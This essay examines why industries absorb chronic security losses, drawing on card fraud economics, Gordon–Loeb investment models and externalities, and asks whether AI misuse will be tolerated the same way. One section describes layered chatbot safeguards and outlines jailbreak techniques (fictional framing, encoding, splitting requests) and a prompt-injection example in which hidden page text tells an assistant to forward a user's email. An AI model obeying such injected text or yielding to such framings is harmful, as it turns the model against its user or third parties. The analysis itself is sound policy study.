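# Why industries tolerate chronic security failure, and whether AI misuse will go the same way

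## What it means to tolerate a security failure

Some industries live for decades with security failures that they know how to reduce. Banks and shops budget for card fraud, email providers filter spam without stopping the people who send it, and software companies sell programs with flaws and fix them later. A *tolerated loss* is a continuing loss from security failures that an industry knows about, could reduce, and chooses to absorb. AI developers may be heading for the same position. They build safeguards to keep people from using chatbots to do harm, but some people get past them, and it is unclear whether the industry will come to tolerate this misuse as banks tolerate fraud.

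Card fraud is the easiest case to follow, because the money leaves a trail.

### One stolen card number

Suppose a thief buys a stolen credit card number and uses it to order $200 headphones from an online shop. *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes five parties to such a payment: the cardholder, the issuing bank that provided the card, the shop (the "merchant"), the acquiring bank that handles the shop's card payments, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard that connects the two banks. The shop sends the card number along this chain to the issuing bank, which approves the sale because the account is open and has enough credit. The money then moves back along the chain and typically reaches the merchant within a few days, according to the FDIC, the US deposit insurer. The shop mails the headphones.

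Some weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. Under *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a rule from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and nothing if the thief ordered over the internet with only the details printed on the card. So the issuing bank takes the charge off the bill and sends the dispute to the acquiring bank, which deducts the $200 from the shop's account. Visa warns merchants in its guidelines that they can lose both the payment and the goods this way. If the shop's account is empty, the acquiring bank has to cover the loss.

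In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie calls this sequence a waterfall. It runs almost automatically, hardly ever involves a court, and in most cases ends with the merchant, who absorbs the loss as a routine business expense, like rent. The cardholder and both banks get their money back, and the thief keeps the headphones. The issuing bank cancels the old number and sends out a new card, but anyone who learns the new number can try to spend with it, just as with the old one.

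Credit card holders generally get their money back after fraud, but debit card holders do so less reliably. The CFPB sets three tiers of consumer liability for debit cards: up to $50, up to $500 or unlimited, depending on timing. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that holders of debit and prepaid cards from larger US banks absorbed 21.8 percent of all fraud losses on those cards in 2023, up from under 2 percent in 2011. Merchants absorbed 65.1 percent of the 2023 fraud losses on payments made without the physical card.

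### Why the weakness stays

The card industry knows about the loss and could reduce it. Since 2003, American shops have been able to use 3D Secure, which has the cardholder confirm an online purchase with a password that the issuing bank can check. *The Economics of Retail Payments Security* (Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, 2015) cites French evidence that such checks cut fraud, yet surveys put the share of US merchants using 3D Secure in 2013 at between 3 and 21 percent. The Kansas City Fed found that US fraud rates on online and other remote debit payments were still rising through 2023, and were higher than the rates for cards in Australia and the European Economic Area.

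It is harder to say whether the industry *chooses* to absorb the loss. McKenzie thinks it does, and calls this kind of fraud "possible by design" because governments and financial firms weighed it against easy commerce and decided to allow it. Hayashi and colleagues describe something closer to a trap. They imagine two competing shops, each deciding whether to adopt 3D Secure when few issuing banks support it. Adopting it saves a shop 2 units of fraud, but the extra step annoys customers, and the shop loses 3 units of sales to its rival if the rival has not adopted it too. The table shows each shop's gain compared with the present, with the first shop's gain before the comma and its rival's after it.

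| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Shop does not adopt | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Shop adopts | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Both shops would prefer the bottom right corner, where each gains 2. But a shop that adopts alone ends up at −1, so neither will adopt while the other doesn't. The top left corner is therefore a *stable equilibrium* (game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium). No party gains by changing its behaviour alone, so the state persists even if everyone would prefer another. The numbers are invented to show only that a whole industry can keep a weakness that none of its members wants.

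In Hayashi and colleagues' game about adopting 3D Secure, a shop that is certain its rival will adopt still does better by holding out, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. This is a harder problem than the chicken-and-egg one they describe, in which each party waits for another to go first, because an agreement to adopt together is worth little unless somebody can enforce it. In another of their games, a strong technology gives two parties 10 each if both adopt it and nothing to a party that adopts it alone, while a weaker one gives 7 whatever the other party does. Both parties can get stuck on the weaker technology, but only out of caution, and each would switch if it were sure the other would too. A regulator's encouragement might be enough where the parties only lack that assurance, but it would do very little where a party gains by holding out.

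### Three kinds of persistent loss

Losses that last for quite different reasons can look identical in the accounts, a similar figure every year with nobody doing much about it.

Some losses are impossible to prevent while still offering the service. For example, a teenager who borrows a parent's phone and knows the passcode will pass almost any check a bank could run. As McKenzie points out, a business could eliminate fraud by never trusting anyone, but then it would have no customers.

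Other losses cost more to prevent than to accept. McKenzie's example is a shop that insists on a firm handshake before every sale. The rule would keep out international fraud gangs, but also every honest customer who lives too far away to visit.

Other losses persist because those able to prevent them do not pay for them. A cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it is usually called an *externality*. For example, the bank that issued a card is well placed to check whether the person entering its number online is the bank's customer. Yet Hayashi and colleagues observe that many US issuers do little to authenticate online buyers, partly because merchants bear most of the loss from fraudulent purchases.

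To tell whether preventing fraud costs too much or the costs just fall on the wrong people, it helps to imagine a single owner who bears all the losses from fraud and the full cost of stopping it. If that owner would still let the fraud continue, prevention costs too much. If the owner would stop it, the loss is an externality, or at least a coordination failure. Someone who owned both shops in the table would adopt 3D Secure, for a total gain of 4.

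Real cases are more complicated, because the cost of prevention depends on what everyone else is doing. Hayashi and colleagues cite figures in which US shoppers abandoned over 40 percent of purchases that went through 3D Secure, against about 14 percent in France, where far more banks and shops had adopted it. An American shop looking at its own numbers would have correctly concluded that fraud cost less than preventing it, even though prevention seems to have been so expensive partly because so few others had tried it. So a firm can sincerely report that prevention costs more than it saves, even when the industry as a whole would be better off preventing the loss.

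### Spam and software flaws

Spam superficially resembles card fraud. Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even if very few people respond. Email providers filter out most of the unwanted mail, but the senders keep sending it. Unlike with card fraud, nobody reimburses the provider for running the filters, or the recipient for the time spent on spam that gets through or for a job offer the filter hid by mistake.

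In software, the failure is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. Developers ship programs knowing that some flaws remain, publish repairs ("patches") as people find them, and leave customers to install the patches before attackers exploit the flaws. If an attacker exploits a flaw first, the customer generally bears the damage, along with people whose data the customer held. Every unpatched copy of a program has the same flaw, so the losses are far less steady than a shop's monthly fraud bill.

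### Chatbots, jailbreaks and misuse

AI developers use layers of defences, called *safeguards*, against harmful use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under precautions meant for systems that might help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), an article by the policy group ARI, Anthropic retrained the model to avoid harmful topics, filtered users' requests and the model's answers, and restricted access to the most capable versions.

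Suppose a user asks such a system how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, may block the question before it reaches the main model. If the question gets through, the main model's training should lead it to refuse. If the model answers anyway, a classifier can cut off the answer. The developer may also check who holds the account and monitor many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Not every product has every layer, and each layer will sometimes block a biology student with a legitimate question.

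A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel, encode it, or break it into pieces that look innocent on their own. When a model has several layers of safeguards, getting past only one may achieve nothing, because even if a prompt keeps the model from refusing, a classifier might then delete the answer.

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to turn the model against its user. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a page, and invisible text on the page tells the assistant to forward that person's email to a stranger. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, from a vendor's blog, distinguishes the two by what they target. Jailbreaks attack the model's safety training, while prompt injection attacks the way an application handles outside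 data. But OWASP, an industry body that ranks software risks, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST has done the same, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification (Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

Prompt injections and jailbreaks differ more in their economics than in their techniques. The victim of a prompt injection is the developer's customer, who can complain or leave. In a jailbreak, the customer is the attacker and has got what they wanted, while any harm falls on a third party who may never have dealt with the developer. Jailbreaks are therefore more likely to create externalities.

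*Misuse* means a person using an AI model to cause harm, whether or not they had to bypass its safeguards. Plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak. A fraudster can ask for a polite email telling a customer to confirm some account details, and a bank clerk could make the same request for an honest reason. A fraudster can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and remove the safeguards. Many jailbreaks also involve no misuse, because the person behind them is a researcher or just curious. A jailbreak is roughly like a software vulnerability, an opening that somebody may or may not use to cause harm. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm people are doing.

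### What the comparison turns on

Who bears the loss matters most. In the headphones case, contracts and regulation assign the loss to a known party within weeks, and that party can at least decide to check its orders more carefully. A pensioner who loses savings to a scam email that a chatbot wrote has no contract with the chatbot's developer and will probably never learn that a chatbot was involved.

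A fix can also move a loss without reducing it. After banks in Britain, France and Canada issued chip cards, which are hard to counterfeit, remote payments, such as those made online, soon became the leading source of card fraud in all three countries. Similarly, a user refused by one AI model can try another developer's model or an open-weight one, and the first developer would still record the refusal as a success.

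Losses from card fraud are also comparatively easy to limit and count. The credit limit caps what a thief can spend on one card, and a disputed charge leaves a financial record. Even so, Hayashi and colleagues note that banks and merchants have reason to understate their losses and security vendors have reason to overstate them. AI misuse doesn't routinely leave such a record. Its worst cases, the ones for which Anthropic set its weapons threshold, have no equivalent of a credit limit, and an average over quiet years would not predict them.

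Finally, an equilibrium is stable only for given costs, and attacks can get cheaper. This can lead firms to adopt better security. If fraud in the two-shop game doubled, so that 3D Secure saved each shop 4 units instead of 2, a shop adopting alone would come out ahead by 1, and both would adopt. Something like this happened in the United Kingdom, where Hayashi and colleagues say rapidly rising online fraud pushed banks and merchants towards 3D Secure with little involvement by public authorities. The British firms were paying for the fraud and could use 3D Secure to reduce it. Where the people who pay cannot do anything about the attacks, cheaper attacks only increase their losses.

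## The case that accepting some loss is sensible

A shop that bears its own fraud losses has to decide how much fraud to accept. McKenzie imagines a newly hired Director of Fraud who must propose a target to the chief executive. McKenzie calls a target of zero "an objectively silly goal", because checks that stop thieves also put off honest customers. Shops nearly always complete more sales when they remove a field from the checkout form. If they let people buy without opening an account, they get more orders and more fraud. McKenzie concludes that "the marginal return of permitting fraud against you is plausibly greater than zero", meaning that a shop that loosens its checks slightly may earn more from the extra sales than it loses to the extra fraud.

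How much fraud a shop should tolerate depends on its profit margin. Suppose a $100 software subscription costs $10 to supply. An honest order earns the seller $90 and a fraudulent one loses $10, so accepting an order is profitable on average if the chance of fraud is below 90 percent. For a $100 gadget that costs the shop $90, the limit is 10 percent. These figures are invented and leave out dispute fees, but McKenzie describes the same pattern in real businesses. Streaming services and video game companies tolerate a lot of fraud, while sellers of game consoles may hold a first order until they have spoken to the customer.

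McKenzie thinks governments should likewise accept some benefit fraud and some cheating on taxes, though few politicians would want to campaign on it.

### Minimising the total cost

In a simple model, let *s* be a firm's yearly spending on protection, including friction (the sales and time lost when security gets in honest customers' way), and let *L(s)* be the loss that remains. The best *s* minimizes the firm's total cost, *s + L(s)*.

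For example, a firm's annual loss might be *L(s)* = 100*e*^(−0.05*s*), where *s* is its spending on protection and both are in millions of dollars. With no protection, the firm loses $100 million a year, and each additional $14 million or so of protection halves the remaining loss.

| Protection, *s* | Remaining loss, *L(s)* | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 61 | 71 |
| 20 | 37 | 57 |
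| 32 | 20 | 52 |
| 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 92 | 1 | 93 |

The first million spent on protection saves nearly 5 million. Each additional million saves about 5 percent of the remaining loss, so when that loss has fallen to 20 million, another million saves only about a million and the firm should stop. If *s* is spending in millions, setting 5*e*^(−0.05*s*) equal to 1 gives *s* = 20 ln 5, or about 32 million.

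The firm knows how to prevent most of the remaining 20 million in losses, but cutting them to 1 million would mean spending another 60 million on protection to save 19 million. If the firm bears all these costs itself, it would be foolish to spend the extra money.

### Card networks as planners

The rival shops in the 3D Secure game got stuck because neither could decide for both. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argue that a card network can make that kind of decision. A network wants its cards to be valuable to their users, so it has reason to care about both fraud and inconvenience, and it can write security requirements into its contracts with banks and merchants. Cooper and Zywicki therefore assume, "to a first approximation", that a network acts like a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker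 in economics who weighs everyone's costs together.

They argue that such a planner would weigh friction as carefully as fraud. They cite a 2016 press report that paying with a chip card took 13 seconds on average, compared with 6 for swiping the magnetic stripe, and a queue multiplies the delay. A false positive, in which a security measure blocks a legitimate payment, can do more damage, because the customer may be buying medicine or baby formula and have no other card. They conclude that the system should minimise the sum of fraud and friction, as in the model above, rather than fraud alone.

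Cooper and Zywicki use this reasoning to explain why the United States adopted chip cards so long after Britain. British telecommunications were expensive, so banks often did not approve payments on the spot, and shops needed a card they could authenticate at the till. American banks could already check each payment in real time. When Britain adopted chips, fraud was about 0.14 percent of the value of card payments there and 0.05 percent in the United States. They conclude that the American delay was an efficient response to cheap telecommunications.

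The history fits their account, but it doesn't show whether networks act like planners, because a network that cared more about banks than about merchants might also have put off an expensive change. Cooper and Zywicki note that consumers absorbed only 3 percent of debit card fraud losses in 2015. That share has since risen sharply, so consumers now have more reason to ask whether the network takes their losses into account.

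### The 37 percent rule

In the worked example, the firm does best by spending 32 percent of what it would lose without protection. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) found that under certain conditions the best amount never exceeds about 37 percent of that loss, however well or badly the protection works.

Gordon and Loeb consider a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. If the firm adds no security, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, and the expected loss is *v* times the potential loss. Spending *s* on security lowers that probability, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. They prove their result for two families of formulas for the reduced probability, *v*/(α*s* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*s* + 1), where α > 0 and β ≥ 1 describe how productive the spending is.

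The exponential example shows where the 37 percent comes from. Let *x* be the number of dollars that the first dollar of protection saves. The best spending, as a share of the unprotected loss, is ln(*x*)/*x*. In the example *x* is 5, which gives 32 percent. If *x* is 20, protection is so effective that the firm needs to spend only 15 percent. If *x* is below 1, the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing. The share peaks at 1/*e*, or 36.8 percent, when *x* equals *e*, about 2.72.

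Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the result to every breach probability that never rises with spending and is *log-convex* in it, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the last. The exponential example and both of Gordon and Loeb's families meet this condition. It is plausible for a firm that can choose among many independent protections and buys the best value first, because each later purchase then removes a smaller share of the remaining risk per dollar.

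But firms can eliminate some threats completely for a fixed sum, a case Willemson (2006) considered in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. As spending approaches that sum, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the little remaining risk. Willemson built examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, yet the best spending in them comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When Willemson relaxed one condition, on how smoothly the risk falls, the figure came close to 100 percent. For example, if spending $90 million would steadily reduce a $100 million loss to nothing, every dollar would save more than a dollar, so the firm should spend the full $90 million. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with earlier counterexamples that departed further from the original model. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 guide to using the model, accepts that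 the 37 percent rule does not always hold.

Nobody has good evidence about which formula describes real attacks. Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured the second of Gordon and Loeb's families, but the study compared it only with the first. The 37 percent ceiling is a theorem about certain formulas, so a manager can't assume that it applies to a particular business. Even where it does apply, the best spending is often much lower. In the first family with β equal to 1, it never exceeds 25 percent.

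*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's rule to AI agents, recommending that an organisation spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls such as human review and circuit breakers. This recommendation is too confident, given the counterexamples. Gordon and Loeb also assumed a fixed threat, but real attackers respond to defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds an attacker whose investment makes the defender's protection less effective, and finds that the defender should spend more than in Gordon and Loeb's model.

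Gordon and Loeb's less famous result may be more useful for understanding why firms tolerate losses. In one version of their model, protecting extremely vulnerable information costs too much for the risk it removes. In one numerical example, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra security is worth buying only if an attack would otherwise have a chance of success between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, the firm does best to add no protection, so on these assumptions it would be right to leave its most exposed data as it is, even though an outsider might call that negligent.

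### Why users ignore advice, and why most escape attack

Individuals make the same calculation with their own time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users are being rational when they choose weak passwords and ignore warnings, as security specialists often complain they do. He reasoned that the effort of following security advice would far outweigh the direct losses from attacks that it would prevent.

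Suppose, purely for illustration, that a piece of security advice takes a minute a day to follow. That is about six hours a year, or $60 if the user's time is worth $10 an hour. If one user in a hundred would otherwise lose $500 a year to the attack it guards against, the advice saves the average user at most $5 a year. An expert who focuses on the user who would lose $500 will find the advice obviously worthwhile, even though the other 99 spend six hours a year on it and gain nothing.

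Herley's title calls users' effort an externality, and it is one in the usual sense, because the people who write security rules don't lose the time that others spend following them. Externalities can therefore produce too much security as well as too little. A bank that makes all its customers change their passwords every month counts the fraud it prevents but probably not the time its customers spend.

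Still, most people ignore the advice and come to no harm in a typical year. This is puzzling if a defence is only as strong as its weakest link, since nearly everybody has a weak link. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain it by the attacker's costs. Somebody who attacks millions of people must earn more from the attacks that succeed than it costs to attack everyone.

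They give the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who knew the name could empty the account, but doesn't know which customers have passwords like that. Suppose it takes $2 of work to learn each dog's name, and one name in 10,000 opens an account with $5,000 in it. The attacker would spend $20,000 for every $5,000 stolen. The careless customer is safe because the attacker can't find them without trying many other customers, which would lose money.

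In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguishes targeted attacks from scalable ones such as spam, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets. An attacker who has to work on each victim individually reaches far fewer people, and so needs victims who are much richer than average and a way to identify them. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) concludes that trying to block every technically possible attack is the wrong approach to financially motivated crime against two billion internet users, though it may suit high-security settings.

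This strongly supports tolerating many vulnerabilities, but the protection depends on how much an attack costs. If software could find a dog's name for 10 cents, the same attacker would spend $1,000 for each $5,000 stolen, and the careless customers would no longer be safe. The argument also applies only to attackers who want a profit. Someone who wants to cause damage and doesn't mind losing money may still carry out an unprofitable attack.

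### Living with insecure systems

In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) makes a broader case, based on how little has gone wrong. He writes that "human beings are incapable of building secure systems", and "if we could build them, we could not live with them". People want more flexibility in their work and private lives than strict formal systems allow. Security experts had been predicting digital catastrophes for decades, and Odlyzko asks why none had happened.

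Accepting some loss can be sensible partly because computer systems are tied to ordinary life, which has defences of its own. Odlyzko's favourite example is the faxed signature. It is very easy to forge, yet businesses came to rely on it in the 1980s while cryptographers were working on secure digital signatures. A single forged fax seldom did serious harm, because it was usually one step in a transaction that also involved phone calls, meetings and bank transfers, which a forger would have had to fake too. Society can also slow things down, for example by having voting machines print a paper record that officials can audit later. And criminals make mistakes, especially when they need accomplices to launder the money.

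Odlyzko repeated the case in a 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity is not very important*, which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) excerpts. Odlyzko writes that the accountants whom security experts had accused of neglecting the danger "have been right", because the problems "have simply not been all that serious". Companies had patched their systems and gradually spent more on security, but they had not carried out the fundamental redesign that experts demanded. Most prominent computer disasters had come from ordinary bugs and human mistakes, and none had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017.

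In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko added that standard measures, such as backups and two-factor authentication, could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. Organisations had known about these measures for decades but often hadn't used them, which Odlyzko takes to show how little the losses mattered to them. But Odlyzko also says that companies that lost large databases of personal information had underrated the risk and "now see that they were wrong", so the accountants' judgment was sometimes mistaken even by the companies' own standards.

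### What the argument assumes

The firm in the worked example bears all of *L(s)*. A firm that bears only part of the loss will spend less than the model recommends, and its decision to tolerate the remaining loss is weak evidence of whether prevention is worth the cost. McKenzie also recognizes that private firms can "spend other people's risk budgets" and that regulation has a place in cases such as identity theft.

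The firm also has to know roughly what *L(s)* is. A card company can add up its disputed charges, but the losses that protection prevented are much harder to estimate. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of an attack or of its success. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sensibly argues that an organisation can't work out what its controls are worth if it can't reconstruct what its AI agents did.

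Finally, the model assumes that no single loss can be ruinous. It treats a 1 percent annual chance of losing a billion dollars as equivalent to losing 10 million every year. A company that earns 30 million a year could absorb the regular loss indefinitely, but the billion-dollar loss would bankrupt it. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and say that their model isn't meant for protecting national or public assets.

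Asked by Communications of the ACM about a devastating military cyberattack, Odlyzko replied that "there will surely be a 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'" and that nobody can know when. But a solar storm or an innocent coding error could also wreck a country's computer networks, and no government can prevent all such events. He therefore wants governments to concentrate on recovering quickly from any of them, while armies and intelligence agencies deal with the few attackers capable of something so large. He thinks businesses should keep backups that are hard to corrupt. He applies the same reasoning to biology, saying that protection against bioterrorism differs little from protection against natural pandemics.

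Accepting some loss works best where people can undo the damage. A company with good backups can restore its files, but an epidemic may kill many people before a vaccine is ready. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), the security specialist Bruce Schneier recommended Odlyzko's essay but worried that things would change as computers gained control of physical machines, when a security failure could lead to deaths as well as lost data.

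## The case that accepted losses come from bad incentives

The firm in the worked example bears every loss it fails to prevent, but many real firms don't. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that computer insecurity is due at least as much to "perverse incentives" as to technical shortcomings. He expected trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

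In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls wondering why British banks had more cash machine fraud than American banks despite spending more on security. British banks could usually blame their customers for the fraud. The economist Hal Varian suggested that the explanation was *moral hazard*, which means carelessness by a party that does not bear the losses it could prevent.

Schneier's *Information Security and Externalities* (2007) makes a similar argument about software companies. A company deciding how secure to make a program weighs extra developers, fewer features and a later release against the patches, bad press and lost sales that flaws will cause. It leaves out what its customers spend on security products, consultants and repairs. Schneier's *What Will It Take?* concludes that security won't improve until the economic incentives change, and that they won't change until voters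 demand it.

### A firm that bears part of the loss

Suppose the firm that chooses how much to spend on protection bears only a share *a* of the loss, and customers or strangers bear the rest. The firm then minimises *s + aL(s)* instead of *s + L(s)*. With the same loss function as before, it spends *s* = 20 ln(5*a*) million dollars a year. If *a* is 20 percent or less, it spends nothing, because even the first million spent on protection would save it no more than a million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

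| Share the firm bears, *a* | Protection, *s* | Remaining loss, *L(s)* | Firm's part of that loss | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 20 | 20 | 52 |
| 75% | 26 | 27 | 20 | 53 |
| 50% | 18 | 40 | 20 | 58 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 80 | 20 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

A firm that bears a quarter of the loss spends about 4.5 million on protection and leaves a loss of 80 million. The total cost is about 84.5 million, which is 32 million more than if the firm bore the whole loss.

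In every row, the firm itself loses 20 million a year, and spending another million on protection would save it slightly less than a million. The 25 percent firm's choice therefore looks as sensible on its own books as the 100 percent firm's, and people inside the firm may not notice anything wrong.

The result is also stable. If the 25 percent firm raised its protection spending to 32 million, everyone else would save 45 million, but its own yearly cost would rise from about 24.5 million to 37 million, so it won't do this unless somebody pays or forces it to.

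Most of the waste is at the bottom of the table. A firm that bears three quarters of the loss does nearly as well for society as one that bears it all, which fits Schneier's view that software vendors should pay for some but not all of the damage. In the model in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015), full liability also leads a vendor to spend too little on preventing attacks and too much on finding and fixing flaws later, partly because the vendor ignores its customers' efforts to protect themselves once it announces a flaw.

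When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, the company bore only part of the loss. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) notes that the attack led to emergency declarations in 17 states and imposed costs on people who had never been the company's customers. An article in CyberScoop describes AI companies' incentives in much the same way. It says they have some reason to pay for defending other people's software, because doing so helps their reputation and they use some of that software, but securing the whole country is not their job.

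### Buyers who cannot judge security

A firm might still invest in protection if customers would pay extra for a safer product. Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof to explain why they often won't. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will pay $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons stay on the market, and once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

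Software buyers have the same difficulty. If thorough testing adds $10 to the cost of each copy of a program, its maker must either absorb the $10 or charge more for a difference that customers can't see. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), add that even the vendor often doesn't know how secure its software is. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) includes a warning that there is still no "security meter" for AI.

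An obvious remedy is to have an expert inspect the product, but it matters who pays the expert. Under an early scheme called the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it was going to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial evaluator, so it had reason to shop around for the one who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and thought the scheme had worked badly in all of them. Certificates for websites may have been worse than useless. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those certified by one large vendor.

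### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is easiest to see when an organisation faces two similar problems and pays for only one of them. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes two kinds of website that thieves used against banks. Phishing sites imitated a bank to collect its customers' passwords, and other sites recruited "money mules", people who pass stolen money on to the thieves, often without understanding what they are doing. Phishing sites stayed online for a few hours, while mule recruitment sites lasted two weeks on average. None of the banks, or the companies they hired to remove websites, actively pursued the recruitment sites. When a bank reversed a fraudulent transfer, the mule often bore the loss instead of the bank.

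The banks evidently knew how to get a website removed, and they did it where they expected to pay. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a phishing site imitates a specific bank, while it is hard to tell which bank a particular group of money mules will harm. Each bank may therefore have been waiting for another to act.

### Pressure to ship early

Some firms would neglect security even if buyers could judge it, because releasing a product late would cost them more than fixing its flaws afterwards. An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it and more developers write programs for it, and switching to another is expensive, so the first firm to get ahead may take most of the market. Suppose six more months of testing would save a firm $50 million in later repairs but raise its chance of losing a billion-dollar market by 10 percentage points. The delay would cost it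 $100 million on average, twice what it would save, so releasing now is more profitable.

Anderson uses this to explain the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered it perfectly rational, though critics blamed it on Microsoft's character. Security can also drive away the outside developers a new platform needs, because it makes their programs harder to write. According to Anderson and Moore, platform vendors therefore tend to ignore security while building their market, then add too much of it later to lock their customers in.

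If every rival spent the same six months testing, none would fall behind, and they would all avoid some repairs. The firms are in much the same position as the two shops deciding whether to adopt 3D Secure. The habit has lasted. *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the Washington think tank AEI, still criticizes companies for putting market share first and assuming they could patch later.

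### When protection depends on many people

In the cases so far, a single firm chose the protection, but often many people have to contribute. Varian observed that someone who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computer from a virus might not spend even $1 to stop that computer from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. In 2016, teenage hackers used hundreds of thousands of webcams and other household devices, infected with malware called Mirai, to disrupt large parts of the internet in North America. Healey and colleagues point out that the owners could have changed the default passwords, but the disruption mostly hurt other people.

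Varian modelled this kind of problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Each party *i* chooses how much effort, *x*ᵢ, to make. It gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and pays *c*ᵢ per unit of effort, so it maximises *v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* combines everyone's efforts. *F* may be the sum of the efforts (total effort), the smallest (weakest link) or the largest (best shot).

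In the total effort case, the party with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work, and the others free ride. That party ignores the benefit to the others, so there is always too little effort. Suppose the table above applies to four identical firms that share the loss equally and whose protection depends on their combined spending. Each firm compares a million dollars of its own money with only a quarter of the savings, so together they spend $4.5 million instead of $32 million. Five such firms would spend nothing. In the best shot case, one party also makes all the effort and does too little.

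More surprisingly, firms acting in their own interest can spend as much as a planner would choose in the weakest link case, where attackers get in through whichever of the four firms spends least. An extra million dollars' worth of protection then requires a million from each firm. A planner would compare the total of 4 million with the whole saving, while each firm compares its own 1 million with a quarter of the saving. Both comparisons lead to spending of about 4.5 million per firm. Varian proved that when the parties are identical, the best weakest link equilibrium is always as good as the planner's result.

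But a firm will spend 4.5 million only if it expects the others to, and all four spending the same lower amount is also an equilibrium. Real parties also differ. If they have equal amounts to gain but different costs, the best level of protection depends on their average cost, while the level they actually reach depends on the highest cost among them. Adding parties tends to make things worse, since one of them may find security especially expensive.

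Anderson and Moore conclude from this that a software company should hire fewer, better programmers and more testers, because a single careless programmer can introduce a flaw, while testers' efforts add up.

### Why an externality may not justify a remedy

Moore and Anderson also report a result less favourable to their general argument. Jens Grossklags, Nicolas Christin and John Chuang extended Varian's model to let each party limit its own damage, for instance by keeping backups. In many of the resulting games, the equilibrium was only slightly worse than the best possible outcome.

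Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, goes further and calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure whenever there is an externality. Dourado relies on *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960), which points out that harm is reciprocal, because protecting one party means restricting another. If a company gains $10 from something that costs its neighbour $5, stopping it leaves the two $5 worse off overall. In the worked example, the last 20 million in losses would cost too much to prevent, so strangers who bore part of them might justly ask for compensation but not for more protection.

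Sometimes an externality makes no difference to what people do. Suppose antivirus software costs $20 and saves its owner $30 and other people $50. The owner will buy it anyway, so nobody needs to subsidise it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Inducing failure* (2012), a blog post about Dourado's paper, suggests that most people already have enough reason of their own to protect their computers. This is plausible for a product people either buy or don't, but less so where a firm can always buy a little more protection, as in the worked example, or where the protection helps only other people, as with Varian's $1.

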